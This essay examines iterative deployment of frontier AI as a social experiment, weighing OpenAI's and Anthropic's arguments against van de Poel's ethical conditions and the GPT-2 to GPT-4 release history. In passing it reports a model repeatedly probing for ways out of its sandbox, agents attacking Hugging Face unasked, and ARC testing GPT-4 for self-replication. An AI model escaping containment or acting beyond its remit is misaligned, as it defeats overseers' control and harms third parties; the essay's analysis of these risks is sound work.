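# Iterative deployment of frontier AI as an experiment on society

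## In what sense is gradual AI release an experiment on society?

Iterative deployment of frontier AI means releasing a series of increasingly capable models and using the experience of each release to prepare the next. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has adopted iterative deployment as a principle, and other developers follow it to varying degrees. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives three reasons for it: the company learns about safety and misuse from real use, society gets time to adapt, and people get the benefits of the technology.

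Critics have described gradual AI release as an experiment on the public. Newspapers often use the phrase figuratively, but years before ChatGPT, philosophers of technology had worked out a fairly exact version of the idea and listed the conditions such an experiment must meet to be morally acceptable.

### What counts as a release

Iterative deployment means releasing a sequence of different models and learning from each release. Staged release is a narrower technique in which the developer gives access to one model in steps, by model size, group of users or permitted use. The standard example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. As Solaiman (2023) recounts in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, OpenAI released it in four sizes over nine months in 2019, smallest first, and studied possible harms with outside partners in the meantime. A company could release each new model to everyone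 on the first day and still practise iterative deployment if it used what it learned.

OpenAI now says its caution over GPT-2 suited a world in which artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks) arrives in one jump, while iterative deployment suits a world of steady progress. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history with this account.

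The word "release" also covers arrangements in which the developer keeps very different amounts of control. The narrowest is internal deployment, in which a developer's own staff use the model for their work. Solaiman, who sorted generative systems from 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access, would class such a model as fully closed. But OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) presents limited use by the company's own staff as a case of iterative deployment, because the staff ran into failures that the company's tests had missed.

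A developer can go one step further and admit trusted testers, outsiders it has picked. It can then block risky uses and revoke access, although testers can share a screen or a password and the developer will not always know. The next step is a hosted product, such as ChatGPT, where the model runs on the company's servers and users type prompts and read the replies. An API (application programming interface) lets programmers send requests to the model from their own software and sometimes train it further on their own data. The company can still track activity and cap requests.

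When a developer releases a model with open weights, it publishes the model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training, and anyone with enough hardware can run or alter the model. Outside researchers can then study it far more thoroughly, but the developer can hardly track misuse, and users can remove the safety filters. Weights sometimes become public earlier than planned. In 2022 Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Solaiman finds that openness generally makes outside audits easier and risks harder to control. This matters for the idea of release as an experiment because a developer that publishes weights gives up most of its ability to see what happens next or to stop it.

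### The control dilemma

The case for releasing a technology before anyone knows its effects starts from a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The social control of technology* (1980). Collingridge argued that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its development, and that by the time the effects show, the technology is often too deeply embedded in society and the economy to control easily. He called this the dilemma of control. The critic Evgeny Morozov quoted Collingridge's own summary in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and once the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive.

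Before launching a chatbot, its maker can retrain, restrict or drop it and lose only its own time and money. But the maker cannot tell how pupils, lonely people or fraudsters will use it. Some years later the effects are visible, but by then schools, firms and other people's software may depend on the chatbot.

One response is to predict better. Most work on the problem in recent decades has taken this approach, according to the Delft philosopher Ibo van de Poel, whose article *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015) provides the standard used below. He thinks prediction is worthwhile but limited, because surprises remain and forecasters tend to focus on exciting but improbable scenarios. His example is "grey goo", Eric Drexler's picture of tiny robots that copy themselves until they have consumed all matter on the planet. Even Drexler came to think it unlikely,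 and it drew attention away from more ordinary questions about nanotechnology.

The other way out is to keep the technology changeable for longer. Van de Poel draws on two older arguments about politics. Karl Popper wanted reformers to replace revolutionary redesign with "piecemeal social engineering", in which they try a change in a limited part of society, see what goes wrong and correct it. Charles Lindblom, a political scientist, argued that planners lack the information and mental capacity to work out a comprehensive plan, so in practice they "muddle through" in small steps and learn by trial and error. Applied to technology, both arguments support introducing it gradually, monitoring the effects as they emerge, and using them to improve the technology and the way it enters society. Van de Poel also cites Aaron Wildavsky, who studied technical risk and argued that a society that puts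 all its effort into preventing foreseen dangers may lose its ability to cope with unforeseen ones.

This answer is attractive, but it works only if the effects of each step show before the next one, somebody is looking for them, and the technology can still be changed at that point. Popper's version also confines the trial to one part of society, which a software launch rarely does. Microsoft gave more than a million people in 169 countries access to its AI-powered Bing search engine within two weeks, according to the Wall Street Journal columnist Christopher Mims (Mims (2023), *For Chat-Based AI, We Are All Once Again Tech Companies’ Guinea Pigs*). Although a million people is a small share of humanity, a trial spread across so many countries is not limited in Popper's sense.

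### From de facto to deliberate experiment

Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little operational experience with it to judge its social benefits and risks straightforwardly. By this definition, Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, was experimental, while a new bridge of a familiar design is not. He admits that the line is hard to draw, and a textbook chapter, *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, likewise treats the matter as one of degree. A technology can also be experimental in one respect and not in another. Engineers have run nuclear power stations for more than fifty years, but that is very little experience for judging how to store waste safely for up to 10,000 years.

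Frontier models seem to fit the definition almost automatically, because the most capable model of the day is usually also the one with the shortest record of use. A fair reply is that its predecessors had plenty of users, and if what their makers learned carries over, the new model is closer to the bridge than to Google Glass. How far it carries over is an empirical question. OpenAI has reported one case where it did not fully carry over. A model built to work alone for long periods kept searching for ways out of its sandbox, the sealed computing environment meant to contain it, where earlier models had stopped.

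On van de Poel's account, every introduction of a new technology is a *de facto* social experiment, because unexpected consequences are likely even after all reasonable efforts at prediction, and people find out about them by living through them. An experiment in this sense doesn't have to be intended, so the term implies neither praise nor blame.

He wants to make this accidental experimentation deliberate and responsible. This requires the people who introduce a technology to ensure that somebody learns from what happens. They must also respect moral limits, because the experiment takes place in society and can seriously harm both individuals and society as a whole. A company that releases a model, waits for complaints and moves on to the next has run a de facto experiment, but not yet a responsible one.

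### Why consent is not enough

In medicine, the obvious moral limit on experiments is informed consent. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, whose engineering ethics textbook appeared in 1983, proposed the same limit for engineering. Van de Poel thinks it fails there. It may be impossible to find everyone a technology will affect, which with AI includes people who never chose to use it. Even if everyone could be found, requiring each person's consent would let any one of them block the technology, however much it benefited the rest. The risk of a drug trial also falls mostly on the patient, while a nuclear meltdown affects a whole region. Finally, consent has to be informed, and the information needed about an experimental technology often does not exist yet.

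Martin and Schinzinger saw part of the difficulty and suggested that a representative group could consent on behalf of people with similar interests and exposure. They left open whether the group must be unanimous. If it must, any one member could still veto the experiment, but if a majority is enough, van de Poel doubts that this still counts as consent.

So he went back to the principle behind consent, respect for autonomy, and added the three others that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made standard in medical ethics: non-maleficence (do no harm), beneficence (do good) and justice. He then identified the principle behind each article of three codes for research on human beings, the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the United States government's Common Rule. He kept the articles that made sense outside the clinic and replaced the rest with new conditions that addressed the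 same moral concerns, which gave him a list of 16 conditions.

| Principle | No. | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | 1 | No other reasonable way of learning about the risks and benefits remains, such as laboratory or field tests |
| | 2 | Someone monitors data and risks, with due care for privacy |
| | 3 | Those in charge are able and willing to change or stop the experiment |
| | 4 | They contain risks as far as they reasonably can |
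| | 5 | They scale up deliberately, to prevent large-scale harm and to learn more |
| | 6 | The set-up stays flexible and avoids lock-in, a dependence that makes giving up the technology costly or impossible |
| | 7 | The experiment does not weaken society's ability to cope with surprises |
| Beneficence | 8 | There is good reason to expect some benefit to society |
| | 9 | It is clear who is responsible for setting up, running, monitoring, evaluating, changing and stopping the experiment |
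| Respect for autonomy | 10 | The people who take part, willingly or not, know about it |
| | 11 | Bodies with democratic legitimacy approve it |
| | 12 | The people exposed have a say in how it starts, runs and ends |
| | 13 | They can withdraw |
| Justice | 14 | Vulnerable people stay out of it, get extra protection or gain particularly from it |
| | 15 | Dangers and benefits fall fairly across groups |
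| | 16 | Harm is reversible or, failing that, the victims get compensation |

Condition 9 fits a little awkwardly under beneficence because Van de Poel derived it partly from a separate idea of responsibility. He did so because a technology has no single trained experimenter in charge, and without a clear division of tasks, the learning that should benefit society may not happen. Condition 11 replaces individual consent with collective approval. A majority might then sacrifice a few people for the general good, and he relies on conditions 12 to 16 to prevent this.

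The clinical codes require expected benefits to outweigh risks, but he requires only a reasonable expectation of benefit because, he argues, unknown risks cannot be weighed. His list also has no direct counterpart to the rules that clinical researchers must register a study in a public database and publish its outcome. This looks like a real gap for AI, because a developer could come close to satisfying every condition in the table while keeping most of its findings to itself, unless the duty to inform people in condition 10 is read very broadly.

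Van de Poel meant each condition as a *prima facie* obligation, binding unless a weightier moral reason overrides it, and he expected the wording to improve with experience. This flexibility makes the framework more sensible but also easier to evade. John Danaher, reviewing the conditions in Philosophical Disquisitions' *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016), wondered whether any were essential or whether people might discard some in the name of progress. He also doubted that the scheme would work in practice for digital products, where society has mostly let the market decide what is legitimate.

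### Who uses the word

Mims wrote in February 2023 that the companies behind the new chatbots were "running a massive experiment—and we are the test subjects". Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at Berkeley, told him it was like putting a possible carcinogen in the drinking water to find out whether it causes cancer, when nobody can take it back. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, accepted that it was an experiment but didn't think that people being guinea pigs was a reason to call it off. He thought it was better for people to know that harms were coming. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech objected that AI at that time had no standards to meet before it reached the public, as drugs and vehicles do.

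The best-known use of the word "experiment", in the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), refers to training runs inside companies, whereas van de Poel's experiment begins when a technology reaches the public. The letter appeared on 22 March 2023 and had 27,565 signatures by early May. Its signatories wanted laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They did not ask anyone to withdraw a product, as the institute confirmed in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). The two concerns overlap, however. The signatories objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", which is close to condition 11, and they wanted society to have time to adapt, which is OpenAI's own reason for releasing models gradually.

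The people who call the release of AI models an "experiment" are mostly critics and philosophers. Developers mostly speak of learning and feedback. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, for instance, recommends "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration".

Some philosophers also reject the label "experiment". Kroes (2015) argues in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* that an experimenter in the sciences sets the conditions and intervenes from outside the system under study. A new technology often depends on laws, institutions and the behaviour of its operators as much as on hardware, and in that case nobody is outside the system. This describes AI release rather well: the developer changes the model while users, schools and legislators change their own behaviour, usually with no control group to show which change caused what. Kroes's argument is a reason to expect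 weaker evidence from a release. It is less of a problem for van de Poel, who claims only that learning happens by trial and error, not that hypotheses are tested. Kroes himself notes that people are drawn to the experimental approach because it calls for close monitoring and the possibility of stopping.

Another objection is that the label adds nothing. Martin Peterson, who had criticized van de Poel before, argues in *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017) that there is no good reason to replace the question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable with the question of whether it is an acceptable social experiment. The new question may still be easier to answer, as the chapter summary in Oxford University Press' *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments* allows, because it breaks down into matters that outsiders can check, such as who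 monitors a release and who can end it.

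## Why do developers say gradual release is safer?

OpenAI's case for gradual release began as a report on its experience with GPT-3, a language model that it started offering to outside programmers through an API in June 2020. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, written by eight OpenAI staff and published in March 2022, said that deployment had taught the company far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have, partly because people abused the model in ways that nobody there had expected or thought common. Its first listed author, Miles Brundage, later accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of GPT-2.

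The eight authors claimed fairly little. They had begun with a small group of users, tried out new uses with a few customers and applied the lessons before giving more people access. They added in a footnote that they were not telling every developer to do the same, and that the approach might not suit every AI system.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI extended the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It wrote that it had to deploy less powerful versions of the technology to minimize "one shot to get it right" scenarios, in which the first serious mistake might also be the last. The 2022 post had dealt with what the company learns, but this one added that gradual release would give people, institutions and lawmakers time to see what was happening, adapt the economy and write rules. Society and AI could "co-evolve" while the stakes were fairly low. In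 *Our approach to AI safety* (April 2023), OpenAI added that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, but thought there was a limit to what anyone can learn in a laboratory.

By 2025 OpenAI was basing the policy on its view that AGI will come through steady progress and not in one jump. If progress is continuous, OpenAI argues on its safety page, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". This is much bolder than the 2022 claim that release was a risk worth taking for the information it produced. It makes release a safety measure in its own right, provided that progress really is continuous.

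### Six premises

OpenAI has not set the argument out step by step, but its statements together rest on something like these premises:

1. AI progress is continuous, so each model is only somewhat more capable than the last.
2. Some risks appear only when people use a model in earnest.
3. Mistakes with present models cost little compared with mistakes later.
4. What a developer learns from one model holds for the next.
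5. People and institutions adapt better by living with AI than by hearing about it.
6. Progress goes on even if a developer holds its models back, so the public would later face a larger jump.

The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, accepts iterative deployment for present models, given proper precautions, but rejects the premise that progress is continuous. He thinks several OpenAI models plausibly introduced something new, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. He worries more about future jumps. At some level of ability, the same advance may both defeat existing safeguards and make failures far more dangerous. If that happens, years of smooth experience will have produced false confidence, and the developer will have only one chance to get safety right, which is the situation it wanted to avoid.

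Even if progress is smooth, it also has to be slow compared with the speed at which people learn from it. Otherwise, AI can advance too far between two releases for the first to prepare anyone for the second. OpenAI's own 2023 forecast raises doubts about this condition, because the company expected the final stages to go quickly once AI could accelerate its own development, even if the transition started slowly. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, thinks that this acceleration has begun. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

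The premise about real use is the most solid of the six, but OpenAI sometimes infers more from it than it supports. Outside users find abuses that a company's own staff would never try, so a developer needs them to learn about misuse. But in July 2026, OpenAI learned about some of the dangers that come from the model's own behaviour through limited use by its own staff, without any public release. So "real use" may sometimes mean use by a few hundred people rather than the whole world. If laboratory tests could reveal everything that matters, van de Poel's first condition would rule out public release as a way of learning, because a safer way would exist.

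OpenAI's view that the stakes are low dates from 2023, when its *Governance of superintelligence* compared the risks of the systems of that time to those of other Internet technologies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman called it the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", according to Samaa TV's *Sam Altman says AI progress may need to slow for public safety*. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

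That forecast may well be wrong. The attack also came from a model under test, so it is only indirect evidence about the dangers of release. But if mistakes now do serious harm, learning by making them is no longer acceptable, at least with the general public as the testers. A developer would then have to learn in confined settings or wait.

The low stakes also count against the fourth premise, that lessons carry over. Amodei argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone in a significant way. He compares using them to study alignment, which means getting an AI system to behave as people intend, to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models an almost endless source of insight. If he is right, developers learned little about alignment while the stakes were low, and they can learn much more now that mistakes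 are becoming more serious. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long been pessimistic about AI, doubts that even the newer lessons will hold for the systems that matter most. If the lessons don't carry over, a company can still defend a release by its benefits or its effect on public understanding, but it can't present the release as preparation for making the next model safe.

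The fifth premise concerns public understanding. OpenAI said in 2023 that first-hand experience of its tools had helped draw people into the debate. This is believable, since few legislators would have spent much time on language models before they or their children had used one. But society needs time between releases to adapt, and a company that releases models more often leaves less of that time, however gradual each step is. Altman seemed to accept this in July 2026, when he said that the industry might have to pace development so that society could "harden" around new levels of capability. If society doesn't adapt between releases, the company still learns from each one and customers still get a product, but everyone else is about as unprepared for the next model as before.

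The last premise is that withholding models leads to a larger shock later. If a company kept training models but showed them to nobody for three years, the public would skip several generations and meet a far stronger system all at once, which would plainly prepare people less well than a series of smaller shocks. This argument assumes that development would continue at the same speed either way, which thezvi doubts. He thinks ChatGPT mattered chiefly because it set off a rush of users and money into language models, and that prompt releases get rivals into the habit of releasing promptly too. On his account, releasing in small steps also makes the steps come faster.

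A developer can also slow release and training at the same time. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Such a pause need not lead to a larger jump in capabilities later, unless competitors continue and make that jump themselves. OpenAI's sixth premise is therefore more convincing as a description of one company among rivals than as a reason an entire industry could not slow down.

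The case for gradual release doesn't need every premise to be true, because learning by developers and adaptation by society are separate reasons for it, and either can hold without the other. The premises of continuity and low stakes matter more because both reasons depend on them. Nobody learns or adapts much from a step that turns out to be a disaster. The case also has an unstated seventh premise, that somebody will act on bad news. According to thezvi, iterative deployment works well only if the developer also uses it to learn when to stop.

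### The limits OpenAI set

In February 2023, OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between benefits and harms shifted. Its examples of harm were helping malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy, and accelerating an unsafe race. It did not say how big a shift would prompt the change or who would measure it.

OpenAI's 2025 safety page calls insights from earlier models or different training methods "useful but not definitive" for future ones. This is a concession, since the page bases its case on learning from the current system. If a model's risks became unacceptable even relative to its benefits, the company would probably test it in secure settings while looking for safeguards. It might then give access only to trusted users or in constrained environments. It might also keep the model to itself and release only a tool or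 technology the model had developed.

In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI said that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people, without being able to align and control them robustly. The same post recommends that AI about as capable as the systems of the time should "diffuse everywhere" with little additional regulation. But if each model is only somewhat stronger than the last, there is no natural border between these two categories. There will always be a decent argument that the next model still belongs in the permissive one, so somebody has to decide where to draw the line.

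In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) still called iterative deployment one of the most important things OpenAI had worked out, but wrote that it was not meant as the company's only safety strategy. He expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further.

A proposal for shared standards, made on 30 November 2026, would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI thinks the most promising basis for these thresholds is perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other tests. The criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

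This is more precise than "the balance could shift", because outsiders could in principle see when a company passes a specific number. Perplexity is only a stand-in for danger, since a model can get better at predicting text without becoming more dangerous, or become more dangerous because someone has connected it to better tools. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* quotes OpenAI conceding that applying the standards would take some judgement.

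Altman was blunter in conversation, saying it would be "very bad" if the world and the AI companies treated the next four years like the last four, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. The last four covered the whole period since ChatGPT's release. He evidently thought that continuing the same way would not be enough, though he wasn't renouncing iterative deployment.

He had also come to think that developers should not focus all their caution on release. In September 2026 he said that older safety policies dealt mainly with deploying finished models, The Free Press Journal reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI now also writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a step is safe, before training runs that it expects to raise a model's capabilities considerably. The original argument for gradual release is of little help at that point,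 because it is about how to introduce an existing model to the public.

### Anthropic's different argument

Anthropic also releases frontier models, but its reasons only partly overlap with OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* opens by saying that the company expects AI to have a very large impact, possibly within a decade, and admits that it does not know how to train AI systems to robustly behave well. Amodei nevertheless argues for building the technology, because if careful people don't, humanity either loses its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian governments.

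Amodei's second reason is that a company can influence its competitors, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that a company that shows responsible practices are possible can use market pressure to spread them. When recruits join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks the effect is stronger for a company in the lead, although he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field.

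Developers' third reason is that safety laboratories have to work with frontier models to do their research. According to the bacteria argument, anyone who wants to learn how powerful AI goes wrong needs access to it.

These are arguments for building frontier models, and a company could act on the third without selling anything to the public. Release matters to them because it brings money and influence. Amodei set out to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, which requires customers. Learning from the public, which is central to OpenAI's case for release, is a much smaller part of his.

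The two cases need different tests. OpenAI's depends on what developers and society learn from each release. Anthropic's depends on whether other companies copy its safety practices, whether those practices are good enough, and whether the gain outweighs the extra speed. Amodei's evidence that other companies copy them is his own account of recruitment. In a December 2026 reply, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suggests that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false impression of what attracts people. He also objects that the company is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so pulls others into both races. Amodei acknowledges that the method still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading, which weakens the case for being first.

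Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, Altman, and Elon Musk of xAI all supported Amodei's call to slow down. Their support shows that they agree speed matters, but it doesn't commit them to Anthropic's reasons for being at the frontier or to OpenAI's theory that release makes the next model safer.

### Is there good reason to expect a benefit?

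All these arguments depend on the assumption that the technology is worth having. Van de Poel's condition 8 instead requires good reason to expect some benefit to society.

In its 2022 post, OpenAI reported very large productivity gains on particular tasks, such as writing advertising copy and summarizing, and new uses such as drawing conclusions from large amounts of written feedback. It had also seen some jobs disappear and others appear, and it admitted that it did not understand the net effects well. It gave fully automated copywriting as an example of a use that helps the people who produce content but may degrade the information that everybody else relies on.

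Later statements about the benefits are more confident, but hardly better supported by measurement. In April 2023 OpenAI reported that users around the world had told it that ChatGPT made them more productive and creative. The November 2025 post mostly says that AI will help with health, drug development, climate modelling and education in the future. A year later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes AI as already accelerating scientific discovery and helping to find treatments for diseases. These claims may all be true, but a company's summary of what its customers like is not a measurement of social benefit. Measuring that would require comparing people or firms that have the technology with similar ones that don't, and counting the people made worse off.

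One outside estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the difference. This is decent evidence that frontier models do valuable work, but it is rather strange evidence for condition 8, because the developer is the direct beneficiary and the effect is the same acceleration that made Amodei want to slow down.

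Condition 8 is easy to meet, and frontier models as a group probably meet it. People use them voluntarily, for work they would otherwise do more slowly, and it would be surprising if none of this benefited society. It is harder to say what the condition requires of a series of releases. Once a capable model is available, only the additional benefit of the next one can justify releasing it. That benefit might be small for someone who summarizes documents and very large for a chemist.

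Altman claims more than the condition requires. In October 2026 he argued that the world should accept some risk of misuse, scams and hacks because the benefits far outweigh them, according to Revell (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*. He may be right about scams, which are familiar enough to count. But nobody can yet weigh the benefits against the risks that iterative deployment is supposed to discover, because those risks are still unknown.

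### An argument that suits the business

OpenAI argues that letting people use its models is good for safety, but it also earns money when they do, so it is hard not to be suspicious of the argument. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* makes a similar point about Altman's April 2026 principles, in which his wish for universal prosperity also justifies buying enormous amounts of computing power while revenue is relatively small.

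The suspicion doesn't refute the argument, because who profits has no bearing on whether progress is continuous or whether lessons carry over from one model to the next. People make the same accusation against the opposite position. In October 2025 David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of spreading fear to get regulation that would favour the company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere.

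When Anthropic announced its training delay on 30 November 2026, eleven days after its stock market debut, its shares closed 15.9 percent higher. Some of the rise may have been unrelated to the announcement, since index funds had to buy the stock that day, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. But if critics can attribute both releasing a model and delaying one to a desire for money, that motive is not evidence of which is safer.

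The motive does affect how far a company's word can be trusted. OpenAI would have good commercial reasons to publish its argument even if the premises were false, so publishing it is little evidence that they are true. The company also holds most of the relevant data, including who misused a model, what its staff noticed and which warnings they overruled, and it chooses what to release. A sincere company would have the same problem, because people who believe in their work tend to look harder for the lessons that let them continue.

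Developers' claims of caution also need checking. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 at a "real competitive cost", but outsiders have no figure for it. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the company's postponed training run or will see the day it starts. It still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

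METR's review is a better example of the evidence needed to support the premises. METR, an outside group, saw internal data, questioned staff and published a finding directly relevant to whether progress is slow enough to learn from. With the same kind of access, outside reviewers could find out how often a release has revealed a danger that tests had missed, and what the company then changed. For now, METR has this access because Anthropic volunteered it.

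## How gradual have the releases been?

OpenAI's case for iterative deployment depends on small steps, but a release can be a small step in one respect and a large one in another. A new model may be only slightly more capable than the last but reach a billion people instead of a few hundred. The developer may also let it run programs and work unattended for hours instead of only answering questions. Judging how gradual a release is therefore requires separate measures of how capable the model is, how many people it reaches and what it is allowed to do.

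Two of van de Poel's conditions apply here. A developer must first use the other reasonable ways of learning (condition 1), and it must scale up deliberately, both to limit harm and to learn more (condition 5). A company that widens access because a small trial went well meets condition 5, but one that does so because customers are impatient does not.

### GPT-2, one size at a time

In 2019 OpenAI published four versions of GPT-2, each two to three times the size of the one before. OpenAI's six-month review of the project gives the dates of the first three releases, and Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) covers the last. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the three larger versions.

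| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | no score given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI used the intervals between releases for research, and by August four partner institutions were studying the 774-million version and the unreleased full model. Cornell studied disinformation, another group studied use by extremists, a third studied bias, and a fourth studied whether software could detect the model's text. OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's finding or malicious use of the 774-million version could change the plan.

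When OpenAI announced the final release in November, it said Cornell's scores had made it more inclined to go ahead, because the full model's text scored only slightly higher for credibility than the previous version's. But the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, and OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, a rate the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted that it could not know of every threat.

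This comes close to meeting condition 5, since OpenAI said in advance what would change its mind and then looked for it. But only capability increased in stages. Anyone could download each version and use it for anything, so exposure and permission were unlimited from the first day, and OpenAI could not have withdrawn any version.

### The dispute over GPT-2

Brundage, who had helped to plan the GPT-2 release, accused OpenAI in 2025 of rewriting this history. He denied that its caution had rested on expecting AGI to arrive in one jump. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that he said OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He considered GPT-2 an early case of iterative deployment, and thought OpenAI was wrong to present it as the approach that iterative deployment replaced.

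OpenAI's posts from August and November 2019 mostly support him. The company justified its caution by citing disinformation, bias and the difficulty of detecting machine-written text, and did not mention a sudden jump to AGI. But Brundage was also defending his own work, since he co-wrote *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's full report on the project. His version also simplifies events slightly. MIT Technology Review reported at the time that OpenAI first withheld the full model and changed to what it called a "staged release" only in May.

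The argument is about the burden of proof. Brundage feared that OpenAI was preparing to dismiss concerns as alarmist and "just keep shipping" unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. GPT-2's harmless record may show that the caution was unnecessary, or that OpenAI sensibly waited until it had some evidence. Nolan also noticed that OpenAI did not mention staged deployment in its 2025 account of its approach.

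### From a waiting list to everyone

OpenAI also limited who could use GPT-3 and what they could do with it. It admitted only a small group of programmers at first, reviewed what they wanted to build and capped how much text they could generate. It had ended the waiting list by March 2022, once it was more confident about detecting misuse.

Releasing GPT-3 on a small scale helped OpenAI correct a mistake. It had limited the length of the model's outputs because it expected people to generate long pieces of propaganda. In a pilot with a few customers, OpenAI found that the limit had little effect on violations of its rules, and it came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater risk.

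OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public for free in November 2022, using a model closely related to those it already sold programmers access to. The release probably increased public exposure more than any other in the series, though the gain in capability was modest. OpenAI called it a research preview and wasn't responsible for all of its popularity, but it could have limited sign-ups as it had with GPT-3.

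ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in 2023. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", a figure that may include users of its other products. A fault that affects one user in a million each week would have affected about 100 people in 2023 and would affect 1,200 now.

Condition 5's two aims conflict here. A trial with a thousand people will almost certainly miss a fault that affects one person in a million, so a developer does learn something from a very large release that it could not learn from a small one. But this justifies going from a million users to a hundred million only after somebody has studied what happened to the first million.

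OpenAI introduced GPT-4 more carefully. It finished training the model in August 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after the public had started using the weaker ChatGPT. OpenAI said that it used lessons from ChatGPT to improve GPT-4's behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that more than 50 outside experts also examined the model.

One of the outside groups, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire resources without help. The early versions could not. But ARC never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better, and ARC could not train the model further to look for other abilities. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and train it further before anyone could judge the danger reliably, but released GPT-4 anyway. Even the best-tested launch of the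 period therefore did not meet condition 1, because OpenAI had identified a safer way of learning and had not used it.

### Days instead of months

OpenAI appears to have shortened its tests considerably afterwards. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that staff and outside groups were getting only days to evaluate new models, according to the summary *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says testing took six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, a later reasoning model. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that a tester called the change "reckless" and thought that more powerful models needed more caution.

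All three articles draw on one newspaper's unnamed sources. The comparison is loose, because GPT-4's six months included fixing problems as well as finding them, whereas the "days" refer to the time testers had. Automated tests can also cover a lot in a short time, but they are less useful for dangers nobody has thought of. Testers find those by trying things, and a few days leave little time for that or for checking whether a fix worked.

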